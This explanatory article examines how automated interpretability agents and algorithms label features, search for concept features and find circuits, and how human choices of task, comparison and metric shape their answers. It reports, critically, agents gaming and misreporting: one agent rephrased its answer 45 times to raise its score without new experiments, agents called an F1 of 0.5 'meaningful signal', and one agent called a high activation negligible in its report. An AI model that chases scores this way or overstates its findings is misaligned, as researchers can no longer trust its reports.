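# Who Chooses the Questions When Interpretability Is Automated

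## What automated interpretability is and what a person still decides

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Engineers choose a language model's training procedure and data, and training then sets billions of internal numbers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. Researchers therefore have to experiment on a model to find out how it reaches an answer, and for a long time they did so by hand, one small part of one model at a time. Automated interpretability gives that work to algorithms or to other AI systems. They label the parts of the model under investigation, called the target model, search for the parts that matter to some behaviour, design and run experiments, and check the resulting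 explanations.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which a researcher sets the task and an AI agent carries out all the experiments. One task uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a competent model completes with "Mary". The researcher gives the system the task, 20 such prompts and a list of the model parts involved. For the small language model GPT-2 Small, the list has 18 attention heads, units that move information from one word position to another. The agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.1, studies the heads one at a time. In each round it reads the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses and chooses the next experiments, inventing new sentences where it needs them. When it finishes with a head, it gives the researcher a short description of what the head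 does, with the main evidence.

Before the agent started, however, the researcher had already chosen the behaviour to explain (name completion), the 18 heads to examine, the sentences that represented the task, the four tools the agent could use, and the form of the answer, a short description of each head. An agent with those instructions can find out that a head copies names, but it has no way to report that a nineteenth head mattered more or that name completion was the wrong behaviour to study. These choices are all part of the question, in the broad sense of everything people decide before an automated investigation starts.

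### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it on. A neuron is a single unit in that list, and its activation is high on some inputs and near zero on others. The simplest kind of explanation matches a neuron to a concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose activation is large at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere. If changing that activation also pushes the model's output towards or away from blue things, it is fair to say that the neuron stands for blue. The effect on the output matters because a neuron can respond reliably to a word without influencing what the model does next.

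Many neurons are messier than this and respond strongly to several concepts with no evident connection, a property that researchers call polysemanticity. So the field turned to features. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that researchers take to stand for one concept, and it may spread over many neurons. In the common linear version, the activations $h(x)$ that a model computes for an input $x$ are approximately a weighted sum of fixed directions:

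$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, and $\alpha_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is present in this input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a trained tool for finding such directions. It is trained to rebuild the activations accurately from a large dictionary of features while keeping nearly all the weights $\alpha_i(x)$ at zero for any one input. An SAE can produce millions of unlabeled features. Somebody has to work out what each one stands for, which is a large part of why automation is attractive.

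Whether features are the right thing to name is unsettled. Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features an SAE extracts may have no causal role in the model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons in a transformer's feed-forward blocks, the layers between its attention layers, are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. That weakens one of the main reasons for using SAE features instead of neurons. Whoever sets up an automated study still has to choose a unit, and the agent will describe whichever unit it is assigned.

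A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a given task. Barez and colleagues explain that in research that looks for the circuits behind a capability, a dataset of queries defines the capability, and a circuit counts as a success if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. The sentences about Mary and John therefore define the task in the experiment.

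Activation patching is the standard way to test whether a component matters. For the sentence in which John gives the drink, a researcher writes a comparison prompt in which Mary gives it, so that the right completion becomes "John". The researcher runs the model on the comparison prompt and saves the output of one attention head, then runs the model on the original sentence with that head's output replaced by the saved value. If the model's preference for "Mary" drops, the head carries information about who gave the drink. If the comparison prompt had instead kept the names in place and changed the store to a park, patching the same head might show no effect, because the information it carries would be the same in both prompts.

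### From labelling neurons to running the study

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a narrow task. It read excerpts of text alongside one neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. A model then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activations, and the explanation's score measured how closely the predictions matched the real values. The procedure covered all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. GPT-4 did not choose the excerpts or run any experiments.

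OpenAI's post of the same title reported that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, roughly one in 300, had an explanation scoring 0.8 or better. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a stricter test, checking whether a neuron activated on all the texts that refer to the concept in its label, and on no others. By that standard even the most confident explanations had high error rates, so a label could predict a neuron's activations well on a sample of excerpts and still be wrong.

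Next, researchers let the language model choose its own test inputs. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of more than 2,000 small functions whose behaviour the researchers knew in advance, including some that imitate neurons that respond to a concept. An agent could call a function on any input, look at the output and try again. In one run, GPT-4 started with cat, dog, fish, tree, car and house. "Car" scored 0.98 and the rest scored almost nothing, so GPT-4 then tried buses, boats, trains and scooters. The hidden concept was road transport, and GPT-4 concluded that the function responded to ground vehicles.

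Other runs went less well, and the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately, mostly because it didn't test the right inputs. Agents tended to start with everyday words such as apple and dog, which reveal nothing about a function that responds only to *The New York Times*. On the concept functions, GPT-4 scored 0.56 when it chose all its own words, where guessing would score about a third. Its score rose to 0.89 when the researchers gave it ten starting words from lists that people had made, whether or not it could then experiment further.

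The agent's experiments added nothing measurable on these functions once a person had supplied good inputs. The comparison somewhat overstates how well people chose those inputs, since two of the ten words already belonged to the hidden concept and nearly revealed the answer. Experimenting helped more on functions that encode facts, such as the capital of each country, where the fixed examples alone gave 0.74, the agent alone 0.78, and the two together 0.92.

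In 2024 some of the same researchers built MAIA, an agent that investigates image models. To explain a neuron, MAIA writes short programs that fetch the images that activate it most, generate new images and edit existing ones, for instance swapping a bow tie for a plain shirt to see whether the activation falls. On artificial neurons with known answers, human judges preferred MAIA's labels to those of human experts 53% of the time. Its developers still found that it needed human steering, because it favoured evidence that confirmed its first guess and drew conclusions from very few images. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) introduces a successor that can reuse results from earlier experiments and write free-form code, instead of fitting each experiment into one fixed function as MAIA had to.

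By 2025 researchers were giving this work to general coding agents. *You and Your Research Agent*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a test of an early version of the company's agent, Scribe. Staff gave it example code for Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, along with an SAE and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and asked it to "find interesting SAE features" related to known biological concepts. Scribe returned several, including feature 2812, which activates on stretches of DNA containing ribosomal RNA genes and which human researchers had already singled out in the Evo 2 paper. The match suggests that the agent is competent, but it is weaker evidence that the agent could find something nobody knew to look for, because staff had asked for features related to known biology.

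In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) go further with a system that takes a topic from the user and has separate agents form hypotheses, run experiments from a library of 32 methods, verify the results and revise. One request they used to compare systems read, in full, "Improve the safety of LLMs from a mechanistic interpretability perspective." Mechanist can run without supervision, but its developers recommend against this. They want people to set the research goals and evaluation criteria to safeguard the reliability of the findings. Checking is being automated too. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) presents an agent, built on Claude Code and Scribe, that evaluates interpretability research partly by running the research code.

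### The decisions that remain

Most of these systems leave six decisions to people: the target, the inputs, the comparison, the measure, the permitted form of the answer, and when to stop. This has begun to change. Mechanist's experiment agent picks its own data, models and metrics for each hypothesis, although the user writes the objective. Other systems get much tighter instructions, and researchers often publish their prompts, so readers can see exactly what the researchers decided.

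The *target* is usually the most explicit item. The instruction file in *From Input to Output* (2026) assigns the coding agent Claude Code a single SAE feature in Gemma-2-2b. The system prompt in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) forbids the coordinating agent to "create or invent new tasks." Instructions often limit the method too. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), the agent's instructions for the observation stage forbid causal interventions, which rules out patching during that stage.

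*Inputs* limit what an investigation can discover. FIND's prompt for numeric functions restricted the agent to testing values between −128 and 128, so the investigation excluded anything a function did outside that range. The prompt also included a hint that the function might behave differently in some interval, with an instruction to describe any such interval. Agents still missed small irregular regions. Someone using an agent to study a real network usually can't give such a hint, because they don't know whether there is an irregular region to find.

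In a patching experiment, the *comparison* is the second prompt, but every other kind of result needs a comparison too. In one Mechanist case study, strengthening a single feature of Evo 2 led it to generate DNA whose proteins had a predicted 56.6% of their structure in the coiled form known as an alpha helix, compared with 43.8% without the intervention. Disturbing the model in any way could in principle cause such an increase, but strengthening a randomly chosen feature gave 43.2%, which rules out that explanation.

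An interpretability agent's score can depend heavily on the *measure* a person chooses. In FIND, GPT-4 described string functions, such as reversing a word or replacing a letter, both in code and in ordinary language. Its code produced exactly matching outputs for 23% of the functions. When a second model used GPT-4's verbal descriptions of the same functions to pick the right input–output pair out of three, the score was 0.82. Schwettmann and colleagues note that vague or slightly inaccurate descriptions can still do well on the verbal test. Whether that is a defect depends on what the description is for. A person also has to choose the pass mark. For a hypothesis about what activates a feature, the instructions in *From Input to Output* require that the feature activate on at least 80% of the texts that fit the hypothesis and stay inactive on at least 80% of a set of borderline texts.

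The *permitted form of the answer* affects what an automated system looks for and what it can report. OpenAI asked for short explanations, and its researchers acknowledged that a neuron's behaviour may be impossible to describe briefly, or may follow a concept for which people have no word. FIND's prompt for concept functions warned that a function might respond to more than one concept and asked the agent to describe them all. Without that instruction, an agent that has found one concept has little reason to keep looking for another.

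A person also decides when the agent should stop, or leaves that decision to the agent. *AnyBottle* (2026), which uses a version of MAIA to label visual concepts, prompts the agent to conclude after 25 rounds. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), a coding agent writes and rewrites statistical models in search of ones that are both accurate and easy to interpret. Whenever it stops, an automatic message tells it to continue, until the user decides that there have been enough iterations, typically 50 to 200. Haklay and colleagues let the agent decide when to stop. Goodfire's experience suggests caution about this last option. Its researchers found that agents are bad at judging when an experiment is complete and when to accept that there is nothing to find, and that they tend to err towards optimism. One agent described an F1 score of 0.5, a middling result on a scale from 0 to 1, as "meaningful signal".

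### Five ways to pose a question badly

Setting these six things well is hard, and people in the field noticed early. Gordon (2024), in *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, an MIT news article about FIND, reported that the team was already working on "determining the right questions to ask" about models in real use. Part of the difficulty is that an agent with a bad question seldom comes back empty-handed. It has a form to fill in, and it fills it in. A question can go wrong in at least five ways:

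1. *It presupposes something false.* A researcher asks which concept a neuron stands for, and the neuron responds to three unrelated ones.
2. *It uses the wrong comparison.* A researcher wants to know how a model picks the right name, and patches in activations from a prompt where only the location differs.
3. *It measures a poor stand-in.* Someone tuning the Evo 2 intervention looks only at predicted helix content, which goes on rising at strengths where far fewer of the DNA sequences still contain a valid stretch of protein code.
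4. *It is so permissive that almost any answer passes.* An agent has to find a description that fits ten excerpts, and "text written in English" fits all ten.
5. *The question that mattered is never asked.* A team labels what activates every neuron, and nobody looks at what the neurons do to the output.

OpenAI's researchers gave an example of the last kind of fault from their own work. A neuron that activates on full stops might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences. Their method would give it the same label either way, and the label would be correct. The other four faults leave evidence that a reviewer could catch, such as a loaded prompt, an ill-chosen dataset or a lax metric, but a reviewer could check every label the team produced without noticing that a question was never asked.

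## Agents that explain or find a single feature

A user can give an agent a feature and ask what it responds to, or give it a concept such as "Portuguese" and ask which of an SAE's 131,072 features represents it. The first request assumes that the feature has a single meaning that can be stated briefly. The second assumes that the SAE learned a feature for the concept, and ideally only one. Both assumptions are often false, and only some of the systems below can report when they are.

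### What does this feature respond to?

The simplest method is still a single pass, as in OpenAI's labelling of GPT-2's neurons. EleutherAI, the research group behind the widely used labelling library Delphi, highlights the activating words in the sentences it gives the language model. In one set of examples, the highlighted phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". Most readers would guess that the feature responds to idioms, but these examples don't rule out that it responds to informal English in general.

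A second step scores the label. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes three common scores, each running from 0 to 1 with 0.5 as chance. For the *detection* score, a language model uses the label to judge which texts in a mixed set activate the feature. For the *fuzzing* score, it judges whether the words marked in activating texts are the ones that caused the activation or random ones. The *embedding* score turns the label and the texts into vectors and checks whether the label lies closer to the activating texts than to the others, so it needs no language model as judge.

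All three depend on the texts that don't activate the feature. If those texts are chosen at random, a label that is far too broad can still separate them from the texts that do. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025) reports that automatic labels tend to be too broad, and that sentences close in meaning to the activating ones expose this error better than random ones.

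Agents can write such near misses themselves. InterpAgent, the system that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando present in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, starts from one or more candidate labels. For each label it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that should not, runs them through the target model and records the activations. Seven metrics then grade the label. Five of them compare the label with the texts, mostly by asking a language model. The other two are statistics on the activations themselves: a p-value, and an effect size that divides the difference between the two groups' average activations by their spread. InterpAgent ranks the competing labels on each metric and averages the ranks:

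$$\bar r(h) = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{m=1}^{7} r_m(h)$$

Here $r_m(h)$ is the rank of label $h$ on metric $m$, so a lower average is better. The agent looks at where the best label did worst and writes new candidates to fix that. It stops when its budget runs out, or when three conditions hold together: the same label stays on top, the average rank has nearly stopped improving, and new controls turn up no more counterexamples.

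One feature in a Gemma-2 model shows what the loop can add. The one-pass label described expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology and troubleshooting, but missed that the activating text was in informal French. It still scored 0.89 on detection, and it beat every later label on another metric that relies on a language model's judgement. But texts written to fit the label activated the feature no more than the controls did, for an effect size of zero, while the best revised label, which mentioned French, reached 2.53. All the revised labels still mention technology, and the agent never ranked a plain "informal French" label, so the results can't show whether technology matters or is left over from the first guess.

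The aggregate results are less convincing than this case. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised label ranked first for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 64% with GPT-4o mini. But each one-pass label was ranked against four revised ones. If all five were equally good and varied independently, a revised label would come first 80% of the time. With GPT-4o mini, on the largest set of 1,500 features, the one-pass label came first for 39%, more than twice as often as the label from any single round of revision. Refinement may well be worth running because it costs little (about 0.6 cents per feature with GPT-4o mini, 34 times the cost of one pass), but these win rates don't establish that it improves the typical label.

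*Multi-shot AutoInterp* (2026) describes agents that revise their explanations after experiments on new text. It reports 7.7% greater prediction accuracy than existing methods on features that are difficult to interpret. One feature that had looked opaque to the researchers turned out to activate on words expressing conceptual parallelism. The researchers conclude that some features may seem beyond human understanding only because earlier studies relied on one-shot explanations.

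### When better explanations score worse

Parkhamchuk and Payne expected an agent with tools to beat one-pass labels because they had checked Delphi's explanations of 50 features by hand and judged that 19 failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described inputs when the feature was about the model's next word, two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long. So they built an agent with a tool for each kind of failure. It could sample weak activations as well as strong ones, write texts to try to disprove its own hypothesis, and steer the model by amplifying or suppressing a feature while the model wrote.

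On 27 features, the agent averaged 81.6% across the detection, fuzzing and embedding scores, and Delphi averaged 83.8%. Parkhamchuk and Payne then asked human interpretability researchers to explain the same features with similar tools. The humans averaged 67.6% and won on one feature.

For a feature that responds to "so far", Delphi's explanation was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The human explanation covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. A careful reader should have recognised a text containing "so far" with either explanation, so the most likely cause of the lower score is the language model that applied them. On the embedding score, which doesn't depend on such a model, the human explanation got 85.9%, close to the 87.5% of the two automated methods.

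Parkhamchuk and Payne draw two conclusions from evidence they call weak. The first is that the scores have a ceiling and penalise the qualifications an accurate explanation needs. A feature's strong activations often look tidy, but more than 98% of its activations are weaker and much noisier, and an explanation that covers them is harder to apply. The second is that the features themselves may limit the scores, because many have no clean one-sentence description. The experiment can't separate these two possibilities well. It covered one layer of one small model. Claude Haiku 4.5 did all the automated explaining and scoring, and a stronger scorer might have handled the human answers better.

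The scores' effect on the agent is clearer. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised its instructions, its explanations came to resemble Delphi's, because explanations like those scored well. In one run, it tested four theories about a feature, then rephrased its answer 45 times seeking a 2% gain, without running another experiment. It seldom used the steering tool, because nothing it could learn from steering would raise its score. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring explanation beat both the agent and Delphi.

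*From Input to Output* scores an agent separately on how well it describes what activates a feature and what the feature promotes. To find what a feature promotes, the agent runs steering experiments, in which it amplifies the feature and records which words become more likely. Because these effects are scored, running the experiments can raise the agent's score. On 100 features, its descriptions of the effects scored 66.7%, against 27.8% for an earlier method that described them in one attempt.

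What a feature activates on often differs from what it promotes. Among 215 features for which the agent had good descriptions of both, 70.7% had an output meaning that was not equivalent to the input meaning. One feature activates on tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. Another activates on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". Many of the differences are fairly small, as when a feature that activates on text about eligibility for a programme promotes "apply" and "file". Still, someone who sees the label "tourism" and amplifies that feature to get more text about tourism in general will get the names of particular destinations.

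This system adds its own assumption by requiring that a passing interpretation also include a clear connection between input and output that the evidence supports. The "progress" feature has no evident connection, so the agent can pass only by finding one that may not exist.

### Which feature stands for this concept?

InterpAgent can also search for features. A user supplies prompts in labelled groups, such as Spanish and other languages, and a statistical test finds features that activate more on one group than on the rest. The test returns far too many candidates. For Romance languages it found 2,453, of which a language model kept 18 as specific and relevant.

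The prompt groups determine what the search can find. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ran the search on the neurons of a small model trained on Python code. Other researchers had already identified, by hand, four neurons in the model that help close quotation marks. The search found two of them. It missed one of the others because that neuron activates on strings with either single or double quotes, without distinguishing between them, while the prompts put the two kinds of string in separate categories.

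*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents carry out such a search. It has 20 tasks covering 17 concepts, including Turkish, job postings, weather forecasts and cats. Three concepts appear twice, at different layers of the target model, Gemma-2-9B-IT. In each task, the agent receives a concept and an SAE with 131,072 features. It writes texts, and a tool returns either the features that activate most on them or the activations of features the agent names. The agent decides when to stop searching and submits one feature. Ten AI models, including Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, attempted every task three times.

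Three scores compare the submission with an expert reference feature, which the researchers took from the public catalogue Neuronpedia or selected themselves. The *rank* score measures how prominent the feature is when the target model reads text expressing the concept. For each text, the evaluator sorts all the features by activation, averaging each feature's three highest values in the text. If $r_f$ is the submitted feature's average position and $r_{\text{exp}}$ the expert feature's, then

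$$\text{Rank} = 100 \times \frac{2\,r_{\text{exp}}}{r_f + r_{\text{exp}}}$$

A score of 100 means that the two are equally prominent, and a feature that outranks the expert's scores higher.

The *activation* score measures selectivity. Each task has eight texts that express the concept, eight that are easy to confuse with it and four that are unrelated. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen text from the first group activates the feature more than a randomly chosen text from the other two, with ties counting as half:

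$$\text{Activation} = 100 \times \max(0,\ 2\,\text{AUROC} - 1)$$

A feature that does no better than chance therefore gets 0, and perfect separation gets 100.

For the *steering* score, the evaluator adds the feature's direction to the target model's activations while it answers 20 ordinary requests. GPT-4o rates how strongly each answer expresses the concept, from 0 to 4. The average with steering is $T_f$. The evaluator compares it with $C$, the higher of two control averages, one without steering and one after adding a random direction of the same size:

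$$\text{Steering} = 25 \times \max(0,\ T_f - C)$$

Multiplying by 25 turns the scale from 0 to 4 into one from 0 to 100.

| | Expert features | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 100.00 | 75.35 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Activation | 98.92 | 92.91 (Kimi K3) |
| Steering | 57.75 | 31.47 (Grok 4.6) |
| Average of the three | 85.56 | 65.82 (Kimi K3) |

Tan and colleagues conclude that agents are close to experts at finding selective features but far behind at finding features that change what the model writes. The researchers had checked most of the expert features on the same 20 texts that later produced the activation scores, which partly explains the experts' 98.92. The agents' tool measured only activations, so they couldn't test a feature's effect on the model's writing before submitting it. Their low steering scores are therefore due more to activations being a poor predictor of steering than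 to a lack of skill.

The steering score also doesn't measure the quality of the answers. For property listings, the expert feature scored 39.4, and two features chosen by agents scored 90.0 and 94.4. With the feature that scored 94.4, 52.5% of the model's answers were incoherent, badly repetitive or otherwise unusable.

### How agents misread their measurements

Agents often designed a good test and then drew the wrong conclusion from it. Claude Opus 5 looked for a Portuguese feature by writing a passage in Portuguese and translating it into Spanish and English as controls. The feature it chose activated more strongly on the English (4.50) than on the Portuguese (3.81), which should have ruled it out, but the agent submitted it anyway. When the evaluator steered with the feature, none of the 20 answers showed any trace of Portuguese.

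GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake when looking for a feature for patients' symptoms. It sensibly tested a medical history with no symptoms, which described a married accountant who doesn't smoke. The feature it chose reached an activation of 70.25 on that text, but the agent dismissed this as negligible in its report. The feature was probably responding to the format of clinical notes. When the evaluator amplified it and asked Gemma to introduce itself, Gemma wrote, "I am a 32-year-old male presenting with a history of hypertension".

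The same agents could also interpret such results correctly. In the cat task, Opus 5 found a feature that scored 32.92 on a sentence about a sleeping cat, then tested it on "Copycat killer" and got 44.00. It concluded that the feature was responding to the letters c-a-t and rejected the feature.

More searching didn't reliably help. Kimi K3 wrote about 39 texts per task and had the best average, while Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote 83 and came sixth. In 27 of its 60 attempts, Opus 5 tested the expert feature directly and then chose another. That isn't always an error, because another feature is sometimes better, as in the Portuguese task.

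### A worked example: Portuguese

"Portuguese" could mean text written in Portuguese, text about the language, or text about Portugal. If an agent compares a passage in Portuguese with an English sentence about a lake, a feature for either of the first two meanings could pass, because the test doesn't separate the language of a text from its subject.

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a better set of texts. This table gives the activations of three features on them. Feature 41424 is the expert's, 68458 is the one three other agents submitted, and 49607 is Sol's.

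| Text | 41424 (expert) | 68458 | 49607 (Sol) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese passage about Sunday mornings | 20.96 | 33.83 | 7.04 |
| Portuguese request for a restaurant table | 26.81 | 0.00 | 6.62 |
| English paragraph about the Portuguese language | 33.67 | 3.38 | 0.00 |
| Spanish translation of the Sunday passage | 0.00 | 7.02 | 0.00 |
| Galician translation of the Sunday passage | 8.62 | 28.92 | 4.19 |
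| List of Portuguese words | 23.08 | 0.00 | 5.04 |

Feature 68458 looks best when the only texts are the Sunday passage and its Spanish translation, but the restaurant request rules it out. The expert feature passes that test but activates more on an English paragraph about Portuguese than on either Portuguese text. If the question was which feature detects text written in Portuguese, Sol's weaker feature is the better answer of the two.

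Kimi K3 had also checked the expert feature against English, but its control text was about Portugal's beaches, wine and maritime history. Kimi accepted the feature because the activation was 0.00, although this control tested only for the country and not for the language.

The benchmark has the same gap. Its confusable texts include English sentences that mention Portuguese, and the expert feature reaches 13.0 on one of them, just below its lowest value on a Portuguese sentence, 14.4. The feature therefore separates the Portuguese sentences from the confusable texts perfectly, and its activation score is 100. Adding Sol's English paragraph to the controls would cut that score to about 85, while Sol's feature would still score 100.

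On the benchmark as it stands, the expert feature averages 95.0 across the three scores and Sol's averages 64.2. The difference is entirely due to rank. Sol's feature had an average position of 643, compared with 13 for the expert's, which gives Sol a rank score of 3.97. Sol's feature was slightly better at making Gemma write in Portuguese, scoring 88.75 against 85.00. Haklay and colleagues warn that comparing agents with expert answers can hide that those answers are subjective or incomplete. That seems to have happened here, since Sol had a good reason to reject the expert feature but still received a low rank score.

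### One feature, one meaning?

In the Portuguese task, Claude Opus 4.8 submitted a third feature that worked, feature 27283, which scored 84.38 on steering. At least three features in one dictionary can therefore switch Gemma's answers into Portuguese, so a request for *the* Portuguese feature has no single right answer. Across all tasks, even the most consistent agent chose the same feature in all three attempts only 55% of the time.

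The opposite assumption, that each feature has one meaning, also fails. *NeuronScope* (2026) attributes vague labels to using a single description for neurons that respond to several unrelated patterns, and uses separate agents to split up the patterns before describing them. *SAGE* (2025) applies a similar idea to SAE features by testing several explanations of each one. InterpAgent allows more than one answer when clearly different labels have comparable support, as it did for a feature whose leading labels were "coding snippets and equations" and terms from medical research.

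The second label, medical research, may have been included because of the metrics used. Its effect size on the feature's activations was only 0.99, compared with 13.07 for code and equations, and it scored well mainly because a language model rated it plausible. A third label, about terms from pharmacology and geometry, had an effect size of 8.54, so the feature probably does have more than one trigger. But a flag for multiple meanings can be wrong if the scores behind it are unreliable.

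An agent that studies one feature at a time can't see other problems, such as *feature splitting*, in which an SAE spreads one concept over several features. The split can be sensible, such as algebra and calculus within mathematics, or arbitrary. Kim and colleagues show two features in Gemma-2-9b that both activate on words starting with "sta". An agent could label each correctly without discovering the other.

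*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. A feature seems to track a concept but fails to activate on arbitrary exceptions, where another feature activates instead. For example, a mathematics feature might respond to "integral" and "derivative" but never to "algebra", because a second feature responds to that word instead. An agent that tests the first feature thoroughly will find the exception and may report "mathematical terms other than algebra". That label is accurate, but someone who uses the feature to find mathematical text will miss passages about algebra, and the label doesn't identify the other feature that would find them.

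Kim and colleagues built DECODE to put people back into this step. A researcher first compares pairs of features that point in similar directions, to catch features that were split arbitrarily. The researcher then reads texts that activate a feature and looks for a pattern before seeing the labels from three language models. If the labels are wrong, the researcher decides whether the models missed a pattern or the feature has none. A classifier extends these judgements to the rest of the 16,384 features. DECODE requires some human reading, but it separates two causes of wrong labels that Parkhamchuk and Payne's scores mixed together.

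Even a perfect search would give an answer that holds for only one SAE. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only their random starting weights. In one comparison, two SAEs with about 131,000 features each had only 30% of them in common. They recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful way of dividing up a model's activations, not as a complete list of the features the model uses.

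The missing 70% may matter less than it sounds. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained SAE. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict the model's output. The unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in text.

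Nor were the unstable features just noise. Suppose that some group of rare patterns occupies a plane in the space of activations. One SAE may describe a point $h$ in that plane with directions $u_1$ and $u_2$, and another with $v_1$ and $v_2$:

$$h = a_1 u_1 + a_2 u_2 = b_1 v_1 + b_2 v_2$$

Both SAEs have found the same plane, but their directions within it differ, so comparing individual features finds no match. Gerasimov and colleagues observed this in a synthetic model where they knew the true features, and argue that it explains much of the instability in real models. For concepts like these, the plane is the answer that would carry over to another SAE. An agent in SAEScientist-Bench could discover this but would still have to submit a single feature number.

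## Circuit finding: how the task, the comparison and the measure shape the answer

An attention head seldom produces a behaviour alone. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and found 26 heads in seven classes. Some early heads detect that a name has occurred twice, heads in the middle layers steer later ones away from that name, and late heads copy the remaining name to the end. The researchers worked this out by hand. Algorithms now search for a circuit's parts, and interpretability agents have begun to explain what each part does. People still set the question for both, and a small change to it can produce a different circuit.

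### ACDC, step by step

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divided the search into three steps. Researchers choose a behaviour, with prompts that elicit it and a way to measure it. They decide what to treat as a unit, such as a whole attention head or a single neuron. Then they patch one connection after another and discard those that don't matter. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), does only the last and most time-consuming step, so it needs five things from its user:

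1. *Task prompts.* One set contains sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small completes with a number above 17.
2. *Comparison prompts*, in which the pattern is absent. For the war sentences, these start from a year ending in 01, so that almost any ending is possible.
3. *A graph* of the model's units and the connections between them, called edges.
4. *A measure* of how much the model's predictions change.
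5. *A threshold*, $\tau$, below which a change doesn't count.

ACDC starts with the complete graph $G$ and prunes it to a smaller graph $H$, working backwards from the output. At each unit it patches the incoming edges one at a time with values from the comparison prompt. It deletes the edge $e$ for good if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H\setminus e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

Here $H \setminus e$ is the current graph without that edge. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities $Q$ is from another, $P$:

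$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_w P(w)\,\ln\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.8, "John" 0.1 and everything else 0.1. Deleting one edge changes these to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a divergence of 0.120. Deleting another raises "Mary" to 0.9 and lowers the other two to 0.05 each, a divergence of 0.044. If ACDC tests each edge against the complete graph, it keeps only the first edge at a threshold of 0.05 but keeps both at 0.01.

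GPT-2 Small has heads called negative name movers, which make the right name less likely. ACDC recovered them only at very small thresholds. It missed them entirely when Conmy and colleagues replaced the divergence with the gap between the model's scores for the two names. Deleting a negative head widens that gap, so the deletion counts as an improvement.

ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges on the war sentences, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. Other results depended heavily on the set-up. On two tiny models with known algorithms, ACDC performed badly when it patched in values from comparison prompts but perfectly when it patched in zeros. In one case, the order in which it visited the edges also affected the result.

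### Comparing methods instead of circuits

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests. Newer methods based on attribution patching use gradients to estimate the effects of all the edges at once. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark to compare such methods on four tasks: name completion, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. It scores a circuit $C$ by its faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour that the circuit recovers:

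$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

In this formula, $m$ is the model's score for the original prompt's answer minus its score for the comparison prompt's answer, $N$ is the full network, and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component patched. If $m$ is 3 for the full network, −3 with everything patched and 1.5 for the circuit, then $f$ is 4.5/6, or 0.75.

Researchers had been using faithfulness for two different purposes, so Mueller and colleagues split it into two measures. With $C_k$ as the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a fraction $k$ of the edges, they are

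$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

A high CPR (circuit performance ratio) means a method finds the parts that help with the task, while a low CMD (circuit–model distance) means its circuits behave like the full model, including the model's faults. A circuit without the negative heads can outperform the full model, which raises its CPR but worsens its CMD. Both measures cover many circuit sizes, so the user's choice of threshold no longer affects the comparison.

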